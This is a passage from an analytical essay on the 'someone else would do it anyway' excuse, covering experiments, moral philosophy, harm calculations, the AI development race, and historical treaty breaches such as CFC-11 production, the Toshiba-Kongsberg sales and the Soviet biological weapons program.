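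The replacement excuse also raised people's estimate of how common flying was by 3.7 points, and they would switch from the train to the flight for a slightly smaller saving. It did not significantly change how socially acceptable they thought flying was. With the apples, the excuse made people find the imported ones more acceptable, but they did not choose them significantly more often. So a change in the perceived norm can't easily explain the change in behavior. Ziegler and colleagues found roughly the same.

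The replacement excuse assumes that someone else will take the seat, while the waste excuse assumes that it will stay empty. Danzer and Holzmann therefore expected the waste excuse to lower people's estimates of how many others would fly, but it raised them by 6 points. Participants may have adjusted their beliefs to suit the choice they wanted to make. The waste excuse may have worked better because it gives people a positive reason to take the flight, while the replacement excuse is only that refusing won't help.

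### From small sums to decisions inside firms

As in Bersoff's overpayment experiment, little besides guilt could stop these participants from taking the money. Managers usually face penalties as well, and the excuse that someone else would do it anyway does not reduce those penalties.

A manager with the figures from the earlier decision model complies, because her expected penalty of 50 and moral cost of 80 together exceed her gain of 100. If she comes to think there is a 50 percent chance that a colleague would break the rule anyway, her moral cost counts for only 40, the total falls to 90, and she breaks the rule. The belief doesn't reduce her expected penalty, because the law punishes the person who committed the offense even if someone else would have done it. If that penalty were 110, she would comply even if she were certain that someone would replace her.

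How well the experiments apply also depends on how a firm makes decisions. In Falk and colleagues' groups, one person's consent was enough to cause the harm. WorldCom sometimes worked similarly, because head office could bypass a manager who refused. When a violation needs everyone's cooperation, for example because an engineer and a lawyer must both sign, any one of them can prevent it, so the excuse should be much less persuasive. Colleagues can also talk to each other, unlike participants in the groups of eight. They can agree to refuse together, as Wasserott and the senior executives who supported him did, but they can also convince each other that refusing is useless.

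Competing companies are rarely as interchangeable as the traders in the unrestricted market. Those traders had identical costs, and any of them could take over a trade within seconds. A rival company may need years to build the same product, or may reach only some of the customers, so a company that holds back may prevent or delay part of the harm. Ziegler and colleagues' result is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what companies will do.

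Managers may also misjudge how replaceable they are. Falk and colleagues' participants overestimated their own influence, which made them more restrained than they would have been with accurate beliefs. In Ziegler and colleagues' multi-unit markets, people came away underestimating how much others cared about the donations. A manager who has watched competitors cut corners could make the same mistake about them. Unlike the participants who earned a bonus for an accurate guess, she may profit from believing the worst about her competitors.

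The experiments give good reason to think that the belief can change what people do, but they can't show how often it does so inside firms. Managers' later accounts don't settle this either. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, helped hide the company's losses and served six years in prison. He later said that if he had ever refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He may well have been right, but the remark doesn't show whether believing he was replaceable made it easier for him to go along at the time.

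## When is "someone else would do it" a sound argument?

Philosophers disagree about whether being replaceable could excuse someone like Fastow. If someone else would have hidden Enron's losses just as well, Fastow would have lost his job by refusing, without protecting any shareholders.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Governments defend arms sales in the same way. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister,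 saying in 2002 that the result of stopping would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply."

Few people accept this argument from a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, even though someone else would usually take the job. But Glover thought it very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. If another scientist would do exactly the same work and nothing else would change, the results are the same either way, and a consequentialist has no grounds for objecting. Butterflies and Wheels therefore seems to go too far in holding that even consequentialism can't justify this kind of reasoning.

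A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did it. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thought this reply failed. If we take into account what other people would do, we have to ask what would happen if every qualified biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, and nothing would change. If we ignore what other people will do, relying on the answer can be disastrous. A country facing a nuclear rival might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and be destroyed because it disarmed alone.

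Glover put more weight on side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead, and his refusal might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues. He could also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to lie for years, and he might become less honest in the rest of his life. But for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers, even the side effects might favor taking the job.

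### Counting the harm

The argument is easier to check as a sum:

net harm of acting = H − (p × R) + S

Here H is the harm the person does, p is the chance that someone else would act in their place, R is the harm the replacement would do, and S is any further harm from rivals the person spurs on by acting. If the result is positive, acting makes things worse, and if negative, acting prevents harm.

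The argument that someone else would do it relies on a subtraction that comes from the ethics of career choice. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) describes a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where the next candidate would have saved nine. By taking the job, she saves one extra life a week. Harm can be counted the same way, as the harm a person does minus the harm their replacement would have done.

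| Case | H | p | R | S | Net harm of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement is equally harmful | 100 | 90% | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| The replacement is worse | 100 | 90% | 130 | 0 | −17 |
| The replacement is worse, and acting spurs rivals on | 100 | 90% | 130 | 20 | 3 |

In the first case, acting still adds 10 to the expected harm because there is a 10 percent chance that nobody else would have stepped in. In the second, acting prevents 17, so the argument succeeds. The third case differs only in the reaction of rivals, which makes the argument fail. With that reaction included, acting prevents harm only if replacement is more than about 92 percent likely (120 ÷ 130).

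People often overestimate p by counting rivals who do the same thing but wouldn't take their place. Suppose two factories each dump 100 tons of waste into a river. If one stops and the other carries on as before, 100 fewer tons go into the river. Similarly, an arms dealer is replaceable if the customer wants one shipment and has two sellers to choose from, but not if the customer buys everything on offer.

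The displaced rival also has to find another job, and may displace someone else in turn. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect". The chemist who loses the weapons job to Glover's scientist may join a weapons laboratory abroad and push out a third chemist there. A complete estimate of the scientist's effect would include every change along the chain, which nobody can measure well. If the chemist does just as much extra harm abroad as he would have done at home, the scientist has prevented no harm by taking his place.

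### What the sum leaves out

The formula adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. MacAskill compares an engineer at a petrochemical company with a trader who speculates on wheat. If the engineer's replacement would have caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because she took the job. The trader makes different trades than her replacement would have, so she hurts some people who would otherwise have been safe. MacAskill thinks the trader's work can still be justified if she does less harm than her replacement or gives away enough of her earnings. But a small surplus of good would not be enough, just as it would seem wrong to cause 100 civilian deaths in a war to save 101 other civilians.

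The philosopher Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, thought it also matters whether an act would betray a person's own commitments. In one of his examples, a chemist named George who opposes chemical weapons is offered a job working on them. If he declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams argued that George's integrity still gives him a strong reason to decline. Glover called a similar idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him.

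Glover objected that other people may suffer so that George can keep his hands clean. He also thought we confuse judging an act with judging a person. Williams had imagined a traveler, Jim, who can save nineteen captives from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth, who will otherwise die with them. If Jim can't bring himself to shoot, we may admire his character and still think he chose wrongly. We would admire him less if he explained that he had read an article by Williams and had to preserve his integrity rather than save nineteen lives. Williams himself thought Jim should probably shoot, but he objected to how easy utilitarians made the choice look.

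Consequentialists have a harder time accounting for complicity. A getaway driver can't defend himself by showing that the gang had a second driver ready, because he knowingly took part in the robbery. Suppose a hundred equally able chemists would each have taken the weapons job. The one who took it made no difference to the outcome, so if we assign blame by net harm, nobody is to blame for the weapon. The formula is therefore better for deciding what to do than for deciding who is responsible afterwards. Fastow could have been right that he was replaceable and also right that this didn't excuse him.

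Leaving a task to others can also be unfair to the people who do their part. Lyons imagined eight men offering to push a car uphill when six would be enough. Anyone who walks away makes the others push harder. Glover saw no such unfairness in staying home from an election, because this doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his essay, replies that leaving the work to others may be unfair even when it doesn't add to their burden. When competitors have agreed to hold back, breaking the agreement is unfair even by Glover's narrower standard, because a company that does so takes customers from those who keep it, and a country may gain a military advantage over them.

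### The case for a more careful developer

A developer that takes safety seriously can use the same reasoning to stay in an AI race it would rather not be in. It may believe that if it dropped out, a more reckless company would take its place at the front. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many safety researchers see their companies as trapped. Either they stop and less conscientious people replace them, or they continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

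In the table's second case, staying prevents 17. A developer at the front may also have opportunities that outsiders lack. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) grants that people inside these companies have vastly more information and resources to do good with. The case also resembles MacAskill's petrochemical engineer more than his trader, because the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone. If the careful developer lowered the total risk, it would leave nobody more exposed to a catastrophe than before.

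Working inside a harmful enterprise can clearly be right. MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. An AI developer can't easily do the same, because it has to work about as fast as its rivals to stay at the front.

The argument also assumes that another company would take the place of a developer that leaves, which is doubtful because rivals are already building their own systems, like the second factory on the river. The careful developer can therefore subtract from its own harm only the harm that its presence prevents, for example by winning customers and researchers who would otherwise have gone to a reckless rival. If it prevents 30 percent of the rival's 130, staying adds 61 to the total harm, not counting the harm from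 any rivals it spurs on. The argument is much stronger if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system decides the outcome for everyone, because getting there first could prevent nearly all of the rival's harm.

Competition may also make the careful developer less careful. Benton thinks it pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt the company too much. In the table's second case, the developer's advantage disappears once its harm rises from 100 to 117. People inside the company might not notice the change if they keep comparing it with a rival that is also getting worse.

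A developer is also a poor judge of its own carefulness. Bengio writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally, and he rejects this argument because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely. If two companies each put their own harm at 100 and the other's at 130, at least one of them is wrong. If both would actually cause 130, the net harm in the table's third case rises from 3 to 33. Bengio admits that he dismissed warnings for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was safe. His admission is a good reason not to rely on developers' estimates of their own harm, though it doesn't show that today's developers are dismissing warnings for the same reason.

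### A race, or people racing?

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher at AI Impacts, questions whether there is a race that anyone could sensibly want to win. She compares developers to cities hauling large wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but this doesn't show that getting its horse inside first is in any city's interest. Grace objects to people using the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination.

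AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes the point with simple two-player games. In an ordinary arms race, each player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. Building is always better in this game because it earns 9 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the rival builds.

The game changes if any building brings a 50 percent chance of disaster in which both players lose 10.

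| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The table shows your average payoff. You now do best by copying your rival, and with these payoffs that holds when the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Below that range you do best to build whatever your rival does, and above it you do best not to build. The payoffs are invented, so the percentages aren't estimates for AI. The example shows that a player sometimes needs to know both how dangerous the technology is and what the rival will do.

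In another of the models, slowing down is best even though the rival is racing and unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The cautious player puts everything into safety and gives up any chance of finishing first, but the rival gets half the benefit of that safety work. Making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance to win unsafely. The result depends heavily on how much of the benefit reaches the rival, and a reckless rival might ignore the research.

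Grace's question doesn't directly refute the replacement argument, which depends on what rivals will do, because a rival that races by mistake can still take someone's place. AI Impacts accepts that silently holding back may make little sense against an opponent known to be racing. But if rivals race because they misunderstand their own interests, better information could change their minds, whereas in a true arms race each would want to build even if the other stopped. The distinction therefore matters most for whether p can be lowered. In Time, Grace compared developers to a crowd on thin ice, where one person wants to sprint because Bob might, and he thinks he would be more careful than Bob, but he would do better to talk to Bob first.

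### What an agreement changes

An agreement to hold back works by making it less likely that a rival would build the system instead. Suppose the careful developer and its rivals have agreed not to build a certain system. The system would cause 100 units of harm if the careful developer built it and 130 if a rival did, and the careful developer's building it would also spur others to cause 20 more. If the agreement lowers the chance that a rival would build the system from 90 to 30 percent, the careful developer would add 81 units of harm by building it (100 − 39 + 20), compared with 3 without the agreement. A breach would probably also provoke more harm than ordinary competition does, because the others would lose their reason to hold back. If that provoked harm rose from 20 to 60, the breach would add 121.

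A signatory who defends a breach by saying that someone else would do it therefore assumes that the agreement is already failing. On these figures, even an agreement that stopped rivals only one time in ten would defeat the argument. The signatory can't use the 90 percent figure from before the agreement as though nothing had changed.

A party to an agreement has a real argument for breaking it if it has good evidence that a rival is secretly building the banned system. But it can usually accuse the rival, demand an inspection or withdraw openly. If it breaks the agreement in secret instead, it leaves the honest parties exposed to two violators. An accusation might sometimes reveal an intelligence source, or withdrawal might take too long, but the party would have to show why the open options would not work.

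Suspicion that others will break an agreement can also lead them to break it. If one signatory cheats because it expects the others to, the others then have reason to suspect it and cheat too. Glover described similar spirals, such as a run on a currency, in which fewer people buy it, confidence falls, and still fewer buy it. In the game with a 50 percent chance of disaster, each player does best to hold back if it expects the other to, so reliable information about each other may be enough to keep both in the agreement.

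Developers that want a joint limit can't always agree on one themselves. Benton notes that companies that did so would currently risk antitrust liability. The absence of a joint limit is therefore only weak evidence that developers don't want one, although they could still ask governments for legal protection.

### Telling a reason from an excuse

Someone can use a sound argument as an excuse for something they would have done anyway, or sincerely rely on a bad one. Outsiders can rarely check motives directly, but they can look at whether the person behaves as though the numbers in the argument matter.

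Someone who relies on the chance of replacement should want to know what it is. In the third case in the table of harms, acting reduces harm by 3.5 if replacement is 95 percent likely but increases it by 9.5 if replacement is 85 percent likely, so modest evidence about rivals could change the decision. A developer that makes this argument should look for signs that rivals are holding back, and slow down when it finds them. Collecting evidence about rivals isn't enough, because companies already do that for commercial reasons. If a developer cites every release by a rival but never notices the delays, it is probably using the argument as an excuse.

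A developer that races only because others do should accept a limit that binds everyone equally. It may have good reasons to reject a particular offer, for example if nobody could verify compliance or if the terms would lock in a rival's lead, but it should then be able to propose terms it would accept. General support for a limit commits a developer to little while nobody expects a deal, so its response to a rival's firm offer is much better evidence of its motives.

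A developer that makes this argument should also act differently from its likely replacement in ways that require sacrifice, as Schindler did. If it claims to be more careful, for example, it might delay a release to finish safety tests even though this loses customers. The fear that someone worse would take its place may justify keeping up with rivals, but rarely justifies pulling further ahead of them.

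Openness about the argument is a less reliable sign. Glover thought that a consequentialist could consistently keep some moral reasoning secret, because people who misunderstood it might use it to excuse terrible things. But a developer that is willing to stop if its rivals do has a strong reason to tell them so, because they can't meet a condition they don't know about.

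## How did people who broke earlier international agreements justify it?

In three well-known breaches of international limits, the people involved hid what they were doing. Chinese factories made insulating foam with a banned chemical. A Japanese and a Norwegian company sold restricted machine tools to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons program while agreeing to a treaty against such weapons.

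In the first two cases, governments had agreed on the limits and companies broke the national laws that put them into effect. In the third, the government broke its own promise. In each case somebody said that others were doing the same. The foam makers said this to a customer, the Japanese employees to interrogators, and Soviet security officers to new recruits.

### Foam makers and a supposed buyer

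CFC-11 makes the bubbles in plastic foam and damages the ozone layer when it escapes. Countries agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol, and it has been illegal since 2010. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) recounts that scientists reported in May 2018 that the air contained significantly more of it than they expected. They concluded that someone in East Asia was making it again.

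The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the source of the emissions. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) gave evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used CFC-11. Producers and traders told EIA researchers posing as buyers that most Chinese foam makers still used CFC-11 because it was better and cheaper. According to UPI (2018), factory owners and operators said they knew it was illegal.

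None of these remarks explains why breaking the ban was acceptable. A low price is only a motive for breaking it. "Most of the industry uses it" would be social weighting if the seller said it to a critic, but it is a sales pitch when he says it to a buyer, because it suggests that the product works and that nobody gets into trouble for using it. A seller who felt no guilt would say it too, and a researcher posing as a buyer can hardly ask him how he justifies the sale to himself.

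The disguise did make the sellers more candid about the facts. One company claimed that it was its region's largest supplier of the liquid ingredients for foam and that it used CFC-11 in 90 to 95 percent of its production. That November, EIA (2018) announced that laboratory tests had confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies in the investigation. China also identified illegal production and use, according to EIA, and the country's plastics industry association called on companies to boycott illegal blowing agents.

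It is less certain that most of the industry used CFC-11. The tests covered only companies EIA had already investigated, and sellers had a reason to exaggerate how normal their product was. EIA calculated that the level of use these companies reported could explain most of the emissions the scientists had detected. This supports the sellers' claim, but the calculation relies on the sellers' own reports.

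The price explains why factory owners would want to use CFC-11, but not why they felt free to. Some may have thought the ban didn't concern them, and others may have told themselves that if they obeyed it, they would lose orders to competitors who didn't. Both explanations are guesses, though the second would fit Sutherland's view of how competition spreads lawbreaking.

### Toshiba Machine's false papers

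During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and 14 other allies used CoCom, a committee in Paris, to try to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union. In September 1987, the White House described CoCom as protecting the West's lead in weapon quality (Reagan Library, 1987). CoCom banned the sale to the Soviet bloc of milling machines that could control their cut in more than two directions, called axes. Machines with more axes can carve the complicated curves of a propeller quiet enough to hide a submarine.

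King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* dates the main purchase to April 1981. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba Corporation, supplied four two-storey, nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg provided the computer equipment to control them. Japan's trade ministry was told that the machines were a simpler, permitted model for a civilian plant in Leningrad that would help improve the electricity supply.

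The most detailed early account is The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, from September 1987. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg altered the machines they sold to the Soviets to a lower standard for shipping, and Kongsberg's employees converted them back in Leningrad. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four smaller machines for $10.7 million, this time without Kongsberg.

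Toshiba Corporation hired two law firms to investigate, and they concluded that people "at the highest level" of the subsidiary had knowingly authorized the sales. The parent company said it had known nothing. Blaming the subsidiary suited the parent, which stood to lose up to $4 billion a year in sales if Congress banned its products. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* describes an August 1987 briefing for American officials on strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent had separately been involved in sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The finding about the subsidiary is better supported. Toshiba Machine acknowledged that it knew the sale was illegal, and its officials admitted falsifying the papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

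When police interrogated them, some employees justified the sales by saying they believed other countries were breaking CoCom's rules too. Employees who had visited the Leningrad shipyard said they had seen a French company's machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" of the kind quiet submarines need.

The employees gave this reason in 1987, years after the sales and under pressure, so it may be a rationalization. If they saw the French machine while installing their own, it can't have influenced the 1981 deal. But it could have made the 1984 sale easier to accept, which is the sequence Minor proposed.

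Their belief was largely true. Norwegian police reported that European and Japanese companies had violated the export controls for ten years by selling computerized technology to the Soviet Union and China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The police also found signs that American companies might have done the same. One of the worst offenders was Toshiba Machine's partner, Kongsberg, whose subsidiary sold the Soviets 140 computerized milling devices through other countries from 1974 to 1984.

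Other companies' violations do not show that Toshiba Machine's sales were harmless. If the French machine had met all the shipyard's needs, the Soviets would have had little reason to spend $28 million on eight more. The employees' argument would have been stronger if a competitor had been ready to supply the same machines, but in the Monitor's account they did not claim this.

Toshiba Corporation's lawyers made a related complaint in public. They said that no punishment of the parent company would be acceptable, and that the United States had singled out no other company except Kongsberg, although British, French, German and other companies had also sold strategic equipment. This objection to unequal punishment would be fair even if everybody agreed that the sales were wrong. The Christian Science Monitor article includes no justification from anyone at Kongsberg.

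Profit explains much of what Toshiba Machine did. The company wanted the contract badly, and the chance of getting caught must have looked small. Even after the scandal, Japan planned only to double its export monitors to 80, while the American Commerce Department alone had more than 500. The trade ministry approved the second shipment without question. When a former employee of a trading company involved in the deals reported them, Toshiba Machine's staff destroyed documents and lied, apparently with their president's approval. The ministry closed its investigation and reopened it only after an American newspaper published the story in March 1987.

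### What the KGB told Soviet scientists

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to a congressional committee, the Central Committee of the Communist Party had approved a massive expansion of the weapons program at the end of 1971. The program grew to 40 to 50 facilities. Few people knew its full extent, but Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the program when he denied its existence to American and British leaders.

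Ken Alibek, a military doctor, joined the Soviet biological weapons program in 1975 and rose to second-in-command of Biopreparat, its nominally civilian branch, before moving to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he recalls that a KGB officer called in the new recruits one at a time and told him the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning the production of biological weapons. The United States had signed it too, the officer said, but "we believe that the Americans are lying." Alibek said he believed it too. The conversation took five minutes, and no official raised an ethical question with him again.

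This is the clearest example in the three cases of a justification that came before the violation, at least for the person who heard it. The officer could have left the treaty out. He mentioned it, which suggests that he expected a young doctor to care about it, and then gave him a reason to think it did not bind the Soviet Union.

Alibek wrote this down more than twenty years later, in a country that had been the weapons' intended target, and saying that his superiors misled him makes him look better. The New York Review of Books also reported experts' doubts about some of the production figures in his memoir. But every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and his coauthor Raymond Zilinskas asked had attended KGB sessions with the same message, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Some of them had found it a crude appeal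 to patriotism. This admission makes their accounts more credible, because claiming to have believed the message would have been a better excuse.

Alibek still had moral doubts after the briefing. He had sworn as a doctor to do no harm, and a friend from medical school asked him, "How can we do this?" About four months into his training, he tried to leave by having his father ask the defense minister for a transfer. The minister refused and wrote that the country could not spare him. Alibek was flattered and worked harder. He also loved the research, and writes that he could not reconcile this pleasure with the knowledge that his results could be used to kill people. Nobody in his group ended up leaving.

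The problem seems to have stopped troubling him over the years. The staff called finished weapons "products" and the Ministry of Defense "the Customer". In 1988 he and three colonels worked out how long it would take to fill missiles with anthrax, and he doesn't remember giving a thought to the millions of people they were planning to kill. When Western inspectors were due, he helped prepare the cover story. "I was a strong supporter of this program," he says in PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, where he describes hiding it as his major responsibility. This is an appeal to higher loyalties, in which the deception itself became a duty.

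### Was the United States cheating?

The Soviets believed that the United States had a biological weapons program, and for a long time they were right. The Americans had a large program until November 1969, when President Richard Nixon ended it. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 reviewed the evidence about American chemical and biological weapons and called for corresponding preparations. But fear of the United States cannot explain why the Soviet program began, because the program started in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one.

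The belief that the United States was continuing its weapons work was false after 1969, but it was not absurd. The treaty provided no inspections that could have disproved it. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons buildings in 1972, their conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. Even some prominent Americans suspected that the work had continued.

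The United States had also spread the false belief itself. The FBI and the Army were using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence, and after Nixon's announcement they had him report that the weapons program was continuing in secret. They ended this deception in mid-1971. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that he did not think the messages had affected the decision to violate the treaty.

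Both judgments could be right, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax because of the messages. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. He also had Central Committee documents that don't mention the messages, but the earliest dates from 1986, about 15 years after the decision, so we can infer little from the omission.

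The documents from 1971 remain secret, so it is still unknown what the leaders believed then. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have seen enough raw reports to know the American program had ended. He adds that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win funding for new weapons. Alibek similarly came to believe that senior officials must have known, and that they had kept up the fiction to give people like him a sense of urgency. Neither had direct evidence of what those officials thought.

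Some of the program's supporters had other motives. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who did more than any other scientist to persuade the leadership, wanted to rebuild Soviet biology after decades in which the state had suppressed genetics. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. But several scientists told him and Leitenberg that weapons did not interest Ovchinnikov, and that he used them to gain influence and money for research. The American threat would have helped him make his case whether or not he believed in it.

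### Looking for evidence of the rival's program

In early 1990, after another Soviet scientist defected and revealed part of the program, Alibek asked the KGB and military intelligence for the locations, commanders and tests of any new American weapons facilities. A few weeks later, two generals came back with a handful of sites he had known about for years. He had already begun to suspect that the American program was smaller than he had been told. He was shaken, but he still could not believe that the United States had no program.

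In December 1991 Alibek toured four American sites with a Soviet delegation. His superior, Yury Kalinin, had told another member to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons." At one site the visitors insisted on seeing a building they suspected was a test chamber. A colonel tasted a pile of gray powder inside and found it was road salt. Another officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to confirm what it was. At a former weapons plant in Arkansas, Alibek picked up a notebook from the floor and saw entries from 1973. He became convinced that the American weapons program was over.

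Kalinin and a colleague nevertheless attached a summary to the delegation's report, claiming that the visit proved the American program still existed. The army's biological weapons directorate recommended that Russia's offensive research continue. Alibek, who calls this the last straw, resigned from Biopreparat. He had other reasons for leaving, including the collapse of the country he had served and his disgust at the attempted coup of August 1991, so his resignation doesn't show that he had stayed only because of what he believed about the Americans.

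Alibek had wanted to know whether the belief was true and changed his mind when he saw that it was not. Kalinin had asked for the conclusion before the delegation left, and he kept it even though the same evidence contradicted it. He was using the claim to protect his organization, so even a perfect inspection would not have persuaded him to give it up, though it could have persuaded the people who worked for him or paid for the program.

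### How the three cases compare

| | CFC-11 | Toshiba Machine | Soviet biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who said that others were doing it | Producers and traders | Some employees | KGB officers |
| To whom | Supposed buyers | Interrogators | New recruits |
| When | During the violation | Years after the sales | Before the recruits began the work |
| Was it true? | Plausible, but the share of the industry is uncertain | Largely | Until 1969 |
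| Did superiors supply it? | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes |

Social weighting appears in all three cases, though among the foam makers only as a sales pitch. The replacement excuse appears in none of the statements quoted here, so these cases provide no direct evidence that it persuaded people who broke international limits. Some of them may still have thought it. The Toshiba employees, for example, might have given it if an interrogator had asked whether the French would have taken the contract.

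The KGB's version differs from the other two because a recruit who accepted it could see the violation as something he owed his country. A foam maker who says that everyone uses CFC-11 makes his own violation look smaller. Alibek had learned at school that the capitalist world wanted to destroy the Soviet Union, so he took the same kind of claim to mean that the country's survival depended on matching the Americans. In the earlier decision model, the moral cost for such a recruit could fall below zero, which would be hard to achieve with an excuse based on foam prices.

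People at Toshiba Machine had better grounds for their belief about rivals than people in the Soviet program did after 1969, but the belief probably mattered less at Toshiba Machine. The first sale was worth $17 million, so the company had a reason to make it whatever the French were doing. Soviet scientists could not profit from a sale, and many were doctors or biologists who might have objected to the work, so the people running the program had more need of a justification. This may be why they gave one to every recruit and Toshiba Machine's managers apparently did not.

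Even in the Soviet case, obedience and ambition explain a great deal. Alibek had a secret posting he could not easily leave, and by the end he earned as much as a government minister. The scientists who found the KGB's briefings crude still took part, so they must have had other reasons or excuses. All three cases are also breaches that somebody exposed. Other foam makers may have believed that the whole industry was cheating and still obeyed the ban, but no investigator asked them why they obeyed.

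## How could the idea of an AI race supply excuses for breaking an agreement?

The KGB officer who briefed Ken Alibek needed only five minutes to explain away a treaty, because Alibek had learned since his school days to expect the worst of the Americans. People who work on AI have heard a comparable story for years, that AI development is a race one firm or country has to win. If an agreement restricts their work, they will already have a reason to say it doesn't bind them this time.

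### Three claims and the people who promoted them

According to the AI race narrative, whoever builds the most powerful AI first will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, and rivals will not stop, whatever anyone else does. On this view, a developer that delays will lose. That conclusion also depends on assuming that following a rule takes more time than the developer can spare and that its rivals don't have to follow the same rule.

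Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety, among other things. They also thought the talk of a race reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies responded. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being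 used as a sales pitch." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

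*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such campaigns, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. This belief is still popular. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump proclaimed in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI have promoted the narrative too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't build powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down and get safety right. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true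 believers with legitimate concerns", while others want government contracts or looser regulation, though the same person can have both motives.

Most of these speakers wanted money or opposed a rule that did not yet exist. Like Sutherland's businessmen who despised the regulations, they did not need a neutralization. But their lobbying shows that the argument is familiar and that lobbyists find it useful. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulation change their position when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. He may be exaggerating his success, but an argument that persuades legislators to reject a proposed rule could also persuade an employee to break an existing one.

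### How real is the race?

AI developers do compete with one another. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for one year, and that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class models. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have talked about AGI. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

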